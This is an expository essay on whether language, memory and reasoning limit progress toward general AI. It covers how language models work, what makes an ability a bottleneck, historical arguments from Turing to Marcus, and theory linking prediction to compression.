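# Are language, memory and reasoning the bottlenecks to general intelligence?

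## What it means to call an ability a bottleneck

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that could do the range of intellectual work people do. Many researchers have suspected that a few weak abilities stand in its way, most often naming language, memory and reasoning. Calling an ability a bottleneck is a stronger claim than it sounds, and people often make it on evidence that supports only a weaker one.

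### General intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and add that people now use the term as shorthand for all sorts of highly capable systems.

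Stricter definitions of general intelligence differ. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call a system general when it matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, allowing for the system's prior knowledge and practice. On Chollet's view high test scores prove little, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all three definitions, partly because, it argues, human cognition is itself not very general. A definition based on human tasks must also specify how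 many of them a system has to manage. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, separates agents that manage most human cognitive domains from agents that manage every one.

A definition near the middle of these is the ability of one system to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, at about the level of a well-educated adult. Under this definition, it is an open question whether a poor memory holds a system back, since the system might get the work done some other way. If general intelligence instead meant having every ability on a list of human abilities, any missing ability would block AGI by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues lean toward this second kind of definition. They test the underlying human abilities one by one so that a system cannot pass by working around a weakness.

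### How a language model works

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that have learned to predict the next piece of text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write an essay, a model draws one word at random according to such probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again, over and over. In the example, once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

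The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words. English tokens match words fairly closely, but one German title of twelve words breaks into 27 tokens. The network consists of numbers, its weights, which determine what it predicts for a given text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The first and broadest stage of training is called pretraining. The network predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more likely. Researchers score the model by its log-perplexity, the average negative log of the probability it assigned to the true next token; lower is better. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

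Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. A language model needs some arithmetic to finish "The square root of 4 is", and it needs a fact about literature to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Language in the narrow sense, understanding and producing sentences, is therefore hard to separate from the other skills and knowledge that good prediction requires, which complicates any test of whether language is the bottleneck.

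Developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and a user's prompt changes only the text the model is given. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can nonetheless pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The text a model can take into account at one time is its context window, which can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The window also includes what the model has already written. It can therefore help to have a model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, because later steps can use the earlier ones.

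### Three places to hold information

Suppose an accountant tells an AI assistant on Monday that the firm has a new format for balance sheets, and on Friday asks it for a balance sheet. Where could the format be stored in the meantime?

Monday's format could be in the context window, if Monday's conversation is still part of the text. This needs no special machinery, but it lasts only until the conversation ends or the window fills up. The format could also be in an external memory, a store outside the weights that the model can write to and read from, such as a file of notes or a database. On Friday, the system then has to find the right note and copy it into the window. Or the format could be in the weights, along with the model's general knowledge of accounting. Putting it there takes more training, which can erase some of what the network knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic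 forgetting. Continual learning means lasting learning from new experience, after the main training, without losing the old. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or inside the context window.

Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds and manipulates information for the task at hand (such as a running total while adding up a column of figures), from lasting memory, which keeps information for days or years. In a language model, the context window does much of what working memory does, while the weights and external stores serve as lasting memory. The match is only approximate, because a context window can hold a long novel, far more than anyone keeps in mind at once, yet a model with an entire ledger in its window may still lose the running total. Burnell and colleagues classify working memory under the control of thought and action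 rather than under memory, because using it takes attention and sometimes reasoning.

They also distinguish two ways for Friday to go wrong that would look the same to the accountant. The assistant may never have taken in the new format, which is a failure of learning, or it may have taken it in and then forgotten it, which is a failure of memory.

### Reasoning

Reasoning requires both drawing conclusions in several steps and doing so on a problem one has not met before. Burnell and colleagues would not normally count automatic pattern matching, however good the answer, and Hendrycks and colleagues restrict what they call on-the-spot reasoning to problems that habits and familiar schemas cannot solve alone. For example, working out how to seat eight relatives at one table so that no two who dislike each other sit side by side is reasoning, at least the first time. Saying at once that the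 square root of 4 is 2 is remembering.

One can usually find out whether a person has met a problem before. This is much harder with a model that has read trillions of tokens, and companies sometimes train on material close to the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase the questions or use similar but different ones. A model whose score falls sharply on the changed questions was probably relying on recall.

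### Useful, necessary, limiting

A bottleneck is an ability whose weakness limits the whole system, so that improving other abilities achieves little until that ability improves. Calling an ability a bottleneck is easy to confuse with the weaker claims that it is useful, meaning that more of it helps, or necessary, meaning that the system fails without it. Nearly everything is useful in this sense.

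An assistant that researches legal questions has to be able to read. But if it already reads as well as any lawyer, reading better won't improve its answers, so reading is necessary but isn't the bottleneck. If it keeps losing track of which clause overrides which, knowing more case law may hardly help until that improves. Arguments about AGI quite often show that an ability is necessary (there can be no general mind without memory, say) and then call it a bottleneck without further argument.

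The bottleneck also changes over time. The economist Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert. When inverting a matrix by hand took days, the inversion rather than the choice of matrix would have been the bottleneck.

Suppose a system has three abilities, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the level of a capable adult. The table shows four ways of combining these into an overall score. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which here is 3 / (1.11 + 1.11 + 10), or about 0.25. The last two columns show the result of adding 0.2 points in total, either by raising both strong abilities to 1 or by raising the weak one to 0.3.

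| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Strong abilities improve: 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | Weak ability improves: 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With a plain average, it makes no difference which abilities the effort improves. With a harmonic mean, perfecting the two strong abilities raises the overall score only from 0.245 to 0.250, while the same effort on the weak one more than doubles the score.

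Choosing between these rules means deciding how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when more of one thing easily makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to model an economy of many tasks. When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and even infinite output from all the others cannot raise total output above that of the scarcest task. They call such tasks weak links.

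The four rules in the table belong to one family and differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for the plain average, one for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and zero for the minimum. The geometric mean is the borderline case. If the two strong scores rose without limit, the geometric mean would also rise without limit, though slowly, while the harmonic mean would never pass 0.3. A bottleneck in the strict sense therefore exists only when the elasticity is below one.

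The choice of mean can affect the result more than anything else. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied this family of means to published scores for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, on ten abilities, one of which had a score of zero. GPT-5's overall score was 58% by the plain average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. The 16% also depends on how the zero is handled. A true zero would make any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would have given about 40%.

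The United Nations Development Programme faced the same decision with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the index moved to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high achievement in one dimension would no longer make up, point for point, for a low one in another. That choice is largely a judgement about what a good life requires, but whether one of a machine's abilities can substitute for another is a factual question that choosing a formula can't settle. Fourati assumes that severe weaknesses limit a system's overall ability, drawing on studies of people and of engineered systems. Burnell and colleagues are more careful. They think there are good theoretical reasons to expect each ability on their own list to matter in practice, but say that experiments have yet to show it.

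A score also depends on the test. An ability that scores 0.1 on a hard test might score 0.6 on an easier one, and then a different ability may look like the weakest. A low score is a reason to suspect a bottleneck, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

### Substitutes

A substitute is another ability or tool that can do the work of a weak ability, so that the weakness no longer limits overall performance. Long context windows are the standard example. A programmer can paste a large body of code into the window, and for that session the model behaves as if it had learned the code.

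Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that filling the window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that build up days or weeks of context. They also argue that search tools compensate for unreliable recall and hide the lack of any memory for the system's own experience. The claims about computation and scale are predictions that later systems can prove wrong. The objection that a workaround is not the real ability is different, and it is weak under a definition based on tasks. If a system gets the balance sheet right on Friday and keeps getting it right for a year, it hardly matters where the format was stored.

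An ability can be a bottleneck for a bare model but not for the product built around it, so it matters what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit this is odd, a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But they see no good way to separate the model from the rest of the system, and a test of the bare model would not show how the system performs in use.

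### Three signs of a bottleneck

If an ability is a bottleneck, we should see three things. First, improving other abilities should barely raise overall performance, as with the harmonic mean in the table. Second, improving the ability itself should raise overall performance more than the same effort spent elsewhere. Third, nothing should substitute for it, even when people with money and motive have looked for a replacement.

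Each sign can mislead when it appears alone. Progress on a test also stalls when the test has no harder questions left. Better training seldom improves only one ability, so a jump credited to better reasoning may come partly from better knowledge. Two bottlenecks can hide each other. With scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the minimum stays at 0.1 if a developer improves only one of the weak abilities, and a careless observer who saw each tried in turn would conclude that neither mattered. The lack of a substitute is the weakest sign over time, because someone may still find one.

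The evidence on whether language, memory and reasoning show these signs comes from theory, studies of human minds, controlled experiments on models, measurements across model generations, tests of separate abilities, observation of working systems and expert judgement.

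## Why researchers named language, memory and reasoning

Until about 2020, the case for language, memory and reasoning as bottlenecks rested mostly on what intelligent tasks seem to demand. Researchers picked a task, worked out what a person needs to do it, and looked for the needs that machines could not meet. The systems they criticised are now obsolete, but whether or not their predictions held up, their arguments explain why these three abilities were singled out from many.

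### Conversation as the test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing liked typed answers because they hide looks, voice and strength, which he thought beside the point, while the questions can bring in almost any field of human activity. His sample interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. (The player declines the sonnet, spends thirty seconds on the sum and gets it wrong by 100.)

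In this game, a machine shows all its other abilities through language. One with perfect grammar but no knowledge of chess would soon reveal that it was a machine. The game therefore tests language roughly as a written history exam tests writing. A candidate who can't write will fail, but most of the marks are for knowledge of history.

Turing also had a practical reason for wanting a machine to understand language. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program for an adult mind. He preferred to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. Rewards and punishments alone would teach it slowly, because each can convey at most one bit of information. A teacher who could also give it orders in some language would need far fewer rewards and punishments. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education can succeed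 as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He was less worried about storage, and thought a billion binary digits, about 125 megabytes, would be enough for the imitation game.

In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later listed four abilities they think a computer would need to pass a rigorous version of Turing's imitation game: communicating in a human language, storing what it knows or hears, reasoning from what it has stored, and learning. The first three are language, memory and reasoning. The list depends heavily on the test, and language comes first partly because Turing chose to have the players communicate by teleprinter. If the interrogator can also check the player's eyesight over a video link and pass it objects through a hatch, Russell and Norvig add computer vision and robotics.

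### Problems that contain all the others

In the 1980s researchers began to call some problems "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives seeing as well as a person and understanding a language as well as a person as examples. According to the entry, every attempt to solve these problems up to 1993 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need, even though they look like separate modules.

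Language gave this impression because understanding a sentence can require knowledge of the world. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed test sentences like "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big". Grammatically, "it" could mean either the trophy or the suitcase. Readers pick the trophy because they know how things fit into containers, and no dictionary or grammar book contains all such knowledge.

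Shapiro argued in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article of the late 1990s, that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. He reasoned that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge.

The argument has a gap, since knowledge is different from skill. Plenty of people can follow a chess column and still play badly. Shapiro also applies the label to reasoning, learning, vision and robotics, so it doesn't single out language. For learning, he asks why anyone would build an intelligent system if they could build a learning system and send it to school. And nobody has proved that a solution to one of these problems converts into a solution to the others, as computer scientists have for NP-complete problems.

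Even if understanding text does require every other ability, that makes language a poor candidate for the bottleneck, contrary to what people tend to conclude. Poor understanding would result from weaknesses in other abilities, and those weaknesses would limit any work on language alone. Language would be the last ability to arrive, which would make it a good gauge of overall progress.

### Learning by being told

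Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, made a more practical case for language in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015). They wanted a machine that could help people with tasks its designers had not foreseen, and they thought it would need two basic abilities, communication and learning. People have to be able to tell the machine what they want, and a machine that masters natural language also gains access to most of what people have written down. Words could even substitute for senses if, for example, a separate program named the objects in an image for the machine.

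They admitted that words are discrete while the perceived world is continuous, and that their machine might miss skills that people pick up by looking around. They treated language only as the machine's interface and did not claim that the machine would think in words.

The training would take place in a "kindergarten", a simple world made of text. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or -1. The learner might first learn to find an apple, then to bring it home, then to find two apples. If the Teacher then asks for one apple and two bananas, the learner should manage without new training by combining skills it already has. The Teacher could call this new routine "prepare breakfast" from then on.

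Mikolov and colleagues believed that the machine learning of 2015 had no way to store learned skills in a long-term memory and combine them. That is why they called a special kind of long-term memory "the key component" of an intelligent machine. Stored facts mattered less to them. Their machine could look up the density of gold on the web, but it would have no substitute for remembered skills.

They also required the machine to be Turing-complete, which means able to represent any algorithm in a fixed length. Their example is repeating a sequence of symbols. A machine with a fixed, finite number of states can't represent copying in general, but it can memorise many particular sequences, so it will seem to have learned to copy if the test sequences overlap with the training sequences. With endless examples, an infinitely large look-up table would seem to learn any regularity. They therefore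 favoured a machine that grows new units as it learns. They also considered a model of fixed size and immense capacity, which is much closer to later language models, but they weren't sure that useful structure could arise in it.

### The 2015 workshop

In the same year, the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted the *Reasoning, Attention, Memory (RAM) Workshop*. Its organisers described the interplay of the three as a key component of solving AI. By attention they meant a learned way of choosing which parts of a memory to read.

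The organisers thought machine learning had done very well at basic prediction, such as classifying texts and recognising speech, but could not yet do deeper reasoning. They attributed this to how the models were built. Most had no easy way to read from and write to a large long-term memory, or to combine what they read with the steps of an inference. To say where a character in a long story left her keys, for example, a model must have stored the sentence about the keys, find it among thousands of others, and perhaps combine it with a later sentence about someone moving them. The organisers saw early signs of progress. One model had learned to sort small sets of numbers, and networks with a large memory had shown somewhat deeper reasoning on artificial material, as memory networks did on the made-up stories of the bAbI tasks.

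The workshop posed nine questions, and seven of them concerned memory. Among other things, the organisers wanted to know:

- what a model should write down and what it should leave out;
- whether to keep knowledge in arrays, in stacks or in the model's weights;
- how to find the relevant item quickly in an enormous store;
- how to compress or forget what no longer matters.

Only two questions were mainly about reasoning: how to build complex reasoning out of simpler functions, and how to evaluate it, including whether artificial tasks are a good way to do so. This balance suggests that the organisers thought reasoning largely meant retrieving the right memories. On that view, memory would be the bottleneck and weak reasoning its most visible effect. This was a guess, but a useful one, because researchers could test it by giving a model a memory and seeing whether its reasoning improved.

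### The brain as a guide

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that an intelligent machine could be designed in a vast number of ways, and that probably very few of them work. Because the brain is the only existing proof that any do, they thought it made sense to consult human abilities and search for similar designs.

Much of Hassabis and colleagues' list concerns memory, because neuroscientists think intelligent behaviour depends on several memory systems. The list includes working memory, continual learning and episodic memory, which records an experience in one go. They describe an artificial counterpart to each. For episodic memory, DeepMind's Atari-playing network stored moments from past games and replayed them, which they compare to a very primitive hippocampus. For working memory, a network with a controller separate from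 its memory learned to find shortest routes on maps like those of a subway, a kind of task that networks without the separation could not do. For continual learning, another method slowed changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

They then turned to what was still missing and used new headings. These were an intuitive grasp of the physical world, learning from few examples, transferring knowledge to new settings, and imagination and planning. Planning is part of reasoning, but language has no heading of its own.

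They also said that if an algorithm performs disappointingly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, more engineering work on it is likely to be worthwhile. This is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the algorithm, and they didn't claim that it did. They used biological plausibility as a guide and ultimately cared only about what works.

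### Slow thought

Four years after the workshop, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, made reasoning the focus of his keynote at the same conference. *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019) borrowed a distinction from psychology. System 1 is the fast, intuitive, unconscious thought people use to recognise a face. System 2 is slow, conscious and sequential, and people use it to plan and reason. Bengio claimed that deep learning had so far mastered only System 1 thought.

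Bengio thought that enlarging datasets, models and computers would not be enough. Networks needed too many examples, depended on human-written labels, and made stupid errors. Above all, they coped badly with new combinations of familiar things. By contrast, a person trapped in a car may think of smashing the window with a headrest, even if they have never seen or heard of anyone doing so. Bengio thought people could do this because conscious thought can recombine concepts at will.

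He also proposed a mechanism in which attention picks a few elements from a large unconscious state to form a thought. A few are often enough, because the concepts people put into words tend to depend on only a few others. To predict that a dropped ball will hit the ground, one needs to know about the ball and the hand that let go of it, but not the rest of the room. Some neuroscientists call this narrow channel the bottleneck of conscious processing. This is almost the opposite of what "bottleneck" means in debates about AGI, because Bengio thinks the narrowness helps.

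In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Goyal and Bengio argued that more data and computing power were "important but insufficient" without further inductive biases modelled on conscious thought. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others, such as the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across an image.

Yet Goyal and Bengio also described inductive biases as "training data in disguise". A learner with weak built-in assumptions can make up for them with more data, and the advantage of even good assumptions may shrink on very large datasets. If data can replace the missing biases, then whether scaling up would be enough depends on how much data it would take, which nobody knew in 2020. Goyal and Bengio hoped to see the advantage of their biases mainly when a learner gets only a few examples of something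 new.

They also separated reasoning from language. Crows and their relatives solve new problems on the spot, so System 2 abilities probably existed before language.

### Rival lists

Other researchers looked at the same machines and named different abilities. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer do as well as an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving rest on a billion years of evolutionary experience encoded in the brain, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer. People underrate seeing and moving because they do both without noticing. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the opposite assumption, that perception is the easy part, back to early AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, held that everything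 of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother.

Around 1990, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built a research programme on a similar idea. He wanted complete robots that sensed and moved in ordinary rooms, and he added behaviours to them layer by layer, without a central store of facts or a reasoning module. If Brooks and Moravec were right, language, memory and reasoning were the easy part of building intelligence. Their argument is strongest for robots and bears less on general intelligence defined by cognitive tasks, except to the extent that thinking itself depends on a body's experience.

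Brenden Lake and colleagues agreed with Bengio that pattern recognition was missing something, but *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) begins its own list with the grasp of objects, number and space that people have from infancy. People use such knowledge to build causal models of the world, which let them explain events as well as predict them, and learn a new concept from a handful of examples. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had tested learning from few examples on handwritten characters from the world's alphabets. Their program represented each character as a small procedure for producing it. Given a single example of a new character, it recognised other examples as well as people did, and better than recent deep learning systems. This was evidence that better learning could close at least one gap between machines and people without a larger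 memory or more steps of deliberate thought.

The longest list came from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, named ten limits. According to him, deep learning:

1. needs huge amounts of data;
2. transfers little to new situations;
3. has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses within clauses;
4. struggles with open-ended inference;
5. is opaque;
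6. combines poorly with existing knowledge;
7. can't inherently tell causation from correlation;
8. presumes a stable world;
9. gives answers that people can't fully trust;
10. is hard to engineer with.

The third and fourth resemble the usual complaints about language and reasoning. Memory doesn't appear at all.

Marcus traced many of the ten problems to a single fault, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks correctly returned some new even numbers but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so nothing in training had taught the networks to copy a final 1. Adding units and layers did not help. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between the examples they have seen and can't reliably go beyond them. He saw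 the same weakness in a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted a distracting sentence into passages that models had to answer questions about. Across sixteen models, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but use other tools alongside it, because he doubted that more deep learning alone would fix the fault.

### What chess showed about such lists

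Before computers played chess well, people listing what the game demands would have included judgement, planning, memory of past games and some sense of the opponent. Turing reported that many people thought an abstract activity like chess would be the best place for machines to start competing with people intellectually. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, chiefly by search. Such a program looks ahead through an enormous number of possible continuations, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and works backwards to the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. As Shapiro explains, the formula only estimates who is winning. Finding out for certain would mean searching every line to the end, which would take far too long.

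So the list described how people play chess, and a machine won without most of what was on it. Shapiro uses the name "machine intelligence" for AI research that accepts any technique that gets a task done, even one that a generally intelligent being would probably never use. Russell and Norvig draw a similar lesson from aviation, where inventors succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels.

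Deep Blue's skill at chess didn't carry over to anything else, although commentators hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. Mitchell recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this way of thinking the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

A defender of the lists can fairly reply that chess is a special case. Search works well in chess because the rules are fixed, nothing is hidden from either player and there is a clear winner, but nobody can enumerate the possible replies in an open conversation. Shortcuts that work for one task may run out as the range of tasks widens, and general intelligence by definition requires range. This reply may well be right, but it is a claim about what machines can do by methods people don't use, and studying how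 people do the tasks can't establish it. Turing saw this difficulty in his own test and conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought this needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. Success in the game would therefore be strong evidence that a machine thinks, and failure would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

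The lists also give no way to rank their items, because a necessary ability need not be the one that holds a system back. Marcus and the workshop's organisers had better evidence, because they pointed to failures of actual systems. But a network that failed in 2015 may have lacked an ability, or it may have been too small or trained on too little data, and the failure looks the same either way. To tell these apart, researchers need either a proof about what a given kind of machine can compute, or an experiment that adds the missing ability and changes nothing else.

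## What theory says about prediction, storage and stepwise computation

Mathematicians proved theorems about what machines can compute before electronic computers existed, and some of those results apply to language models. The proofs concern idealised machines with ideal settings, so they establish what is possible rather than what any trained model does.

### Prediction as compression

The formula for a language model's log-perplexity, or average surprise, over a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, is

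log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. With base-2 logarithms, the sum is in bits. A token the model gave probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, one it gave 1/4 adds 2 bits, and one it gave 1 adds nothing.

These are the same bits that a file takes up on a disk. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can store messages in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy, which is the average surprise of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how a method called arithmetic coding can use any predictor to compress a file to very nearly as many bits as the predictor's total surprise on that file.

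Suppose messages use only the letters A, B and C, and a model always gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. To encode BAA, the encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals as wide as the letters' probabilities. A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75 and C gets 0.75 to 1. The first letter is B, so the encoder keeps 0.5 to 0.75 and divides it in the same proportions. The second letter, A, narrows the interval to 0.5 to 0.625, and the third narrows it to 0.5 to 0.5625. This final interval is 1/16 wide, and the four binary digits 1000 are enough to identify it. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover BAA.

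The surprises also add up to four bits (2 + 1 + 1), so the log-perplexity is 4/3, or 1.33 bits per letter. A model that gave each letter a probability of 1/3 would need about 4.75 bits for the same message, and one that gave every true letter a probability of 1/2 would need 3. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message, however long it is.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding an A to a file makes the compressed version one bit longer, the compressor has in effect given A a probability of 1/2. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate images with gzip, an ordinary compression program, though the images were noisy. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a formal proof that accurate next-token prediction and near-optimal compression are equivalent up to an additive constant.

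Delétang and colleagues also used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, against 32.3% for gzip. Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, beating PNG, a format designed for images, although its training data was mostly text. It did this by learning the regularities of each patch from the earlier part of that patch. Log-perplexity therefore measures something broader than skill with language. These compression figures exclude the model itself. Including Chinchilla's weights would make the compressed Wikipedia file 140 times the size of the original.

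### What a perfect predictor would need

Suppose a text contains "4,817 × 6,293 =" followed by the answer, 30,313,381. A model that has learned only what products look like can predict the first digit fairly well from the rough size of the two numbers, and the last because 7 times 3 ends in 1. For the six digits in between, it can do no better than give all ten possibilities equal probability. Its loss is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit, which comes to about 20 bits for the six. A model that has learned to multiply has almost no loss on these digits, and learning more English would not close the gap.

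The same is true of the next move in a recorded chess game, or the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. A perfect predictor would have to reproduce, in some way, whatever process generated the text. Jakub Pachocki, who leads advanced model development at OpenAI, describes pretraining similarly. According to The Decoder, he says the model builds a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality.

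The argument needs two qualifications. First, a perfect predictor would also predict people's mistakes, because they are part of the process that produces text. If half the pupils who copied out the multiplication got it wrong, the predictor would give half its probability to wrong answers. Second, the incentive to learn multiplication can be tiny, because log-perplexity is an average over all tokens. If one such sum turns up in every million tokens, learning to multiply improves the average by 0.00002 bits. A model could lower its log-perplexity a good deal by getting better at ordinary prose, without learning any arithmetic.

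### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that, in a precise sense, nobody can beat by much. It runs every predictor that can be written as a computer program and takes a weighted average of their predictions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As the text comes in, the programs that predicted it badly lose influence.

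Delétang and colleagues give a guarantee that the total surprise of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any single program by at most the program's length in bits. For example, if a 10,000-bit program captures everything predictable about a million-token text, Solomonoff's predictor does worse than that program by at most 0.01 bits per token on average, even though it starts without knowing which program that is. This per-token bound shrinks as the text gets longer.

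Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, built an ideal agent called AIXI on top of this predictor. For every sequence of actions it could take, AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict what it would observe and how much reward it would get. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. Hutter also set up a €500,000 prize for compressing a large extract from Wikipedia, chosen to represent human knowledge, because he thinks better compression takes more intelligence.

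In Hutter's theory, AIXI has a perfect record of everything it has observed and unlimited time to compute. Nobody could build it, because no program can calculate even Solomonoff's predictions exactly. Since the theory assumes memory and reasoning without limits, it can't prove that good prediction is all an intelligent agent needs, or show how much a machine with limited memory and time would gain from predicting better.

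A trained model also falls short of the ideal for more ordinary reasons. It has a fixed number of weights, it has seen a finite amount of text, and training may not find the best weights. Even a model that predicts single tokens well may write poor long passages, because small errors build up when it continues from its own output, as Delétang and colleagues point out. The size of the remaining gap can only be estimated. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link between prediction and compression to Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. In the 1951 paper, Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts and concluded that English carries very roughly one bit per letter. OpenAI has since measured the log-perplexity of its own models.

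### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that learning to predict text can never amount to understanding it. They defined form as the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between these and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to convey. They argued that a system that has seen only form has nothing to learn this relation from. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

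In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with the sort of praise it has seen before. But when a bear attacks and the islander, who has only a few sticks, asks how to use them as a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

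Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current language models give sensible advice. This weakens the example more than the argument, because the octopus could learn only from two people's chats, while the models were trained on text that includes survival manuals. Bender and Koller could also point out that developers now train models on images and with rewards, which goes beyond form.

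A better reply comes from the link between prediction and compression. People who write about bears have mostly seen bears or read someone who has, so facts about bears help to predict what they write, and a good enough predictor will pick those facts up. But a model can't learn from text alone which things the words refer to. If someone swapped "coconut" and "mango" in every text ever written, a model could predict the new texts exactly as well as the old ones. Bender and Koller emphasize this limit and say the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts; people understand "unicorn", for example, although unicorns don't exist.

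Whether this counts as understanding depends on the definition. If general intelligence is defined by tasks, the missing link between words and things matters only if it makes a system fail at them. A robot that has to fetch the coconut needs the link, but a system that drafts contracts may not, because the contract, the instructions and the client's complaints all reach it as text.

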